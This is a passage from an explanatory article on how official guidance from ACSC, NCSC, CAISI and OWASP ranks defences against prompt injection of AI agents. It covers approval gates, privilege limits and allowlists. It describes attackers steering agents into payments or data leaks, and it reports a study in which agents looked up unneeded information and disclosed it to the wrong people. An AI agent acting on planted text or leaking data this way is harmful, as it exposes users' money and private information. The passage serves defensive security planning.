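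Permissions can't prevent a false answer that requires no forbidden tool call. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that agents show where key parts of a response came from. It also advises checking critical facts against several sources.

These checks are better at catching false statements than omissions. An agent could cite a correct source for every sentence in an inbox summary and still leave out a contract deadline. Ordinary software could reduce this risk by listing the messages that the summary doesn't mention.

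### What official guidance puts first

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 gives more weight to the consequences of an action than to the measured success rate of attacks, though some of it is more specific than the rest. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the centre's approach in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can now reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases. David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a solution, so developers should consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

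This amounts to setting the success rate to 100% in the expected-loss formula. The expected loss per attempt would then be $5,000 for the payment and $20 for the calendar edit. This is a sensible starting point when nobody has good measurements, though it doesn't lower the estimate for a model that is harder to attack.

David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. A stranger has no right to make payments from the user's account, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from consulting the user's private files to write a reply. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

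The joint guidance from May 2026 comes closest to a list of priorities. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They give system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that should need human approval. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, which investigators would need after an attack. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions require approval.

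Including network traffic helps with substitution because it covers searches and page requests as well as email. But a browsing agent makes these requests constantly, and asking for approval each time would quickly become unworkable. A list of permitted destinations would be more practical for routine traffic, with approval required for any other destination.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Meta's rule is more permissive because it lets an agent access private data if the developer restricts one of the other two properties.

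In interim advice added in August 2026, the NCSC warned organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants additional safeguards where the consequences of a failure would exceed the organisation's tolerance for risk. Each organisation therefore has to decide which of its tools meet that condition, at least until the NCSC publishes its formal guidance.

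CAISI recommends looking at success rates and consequences for each target action, but it doesn't give a general order of priority. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. That ranking covers vulnerabilities, so a company can't use it to decide whether to protect payments before email.

The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes have studied data leaks that occur without an attacker. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as preparing for a new employee or handling a refund. No agent completed all of them correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task but looked up information they didn't need or disclosed it to the wrong people.

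This evaluation affects how much a safeguard is worth, although it doesn't rank tools. A detector for planted text doesn't prevent these ordinary mistakes, but limits on what an agent can read and whom it can contact could prevent some of them, as well as some attacks. A company that counts only attacks will therefore undervalue those limits.
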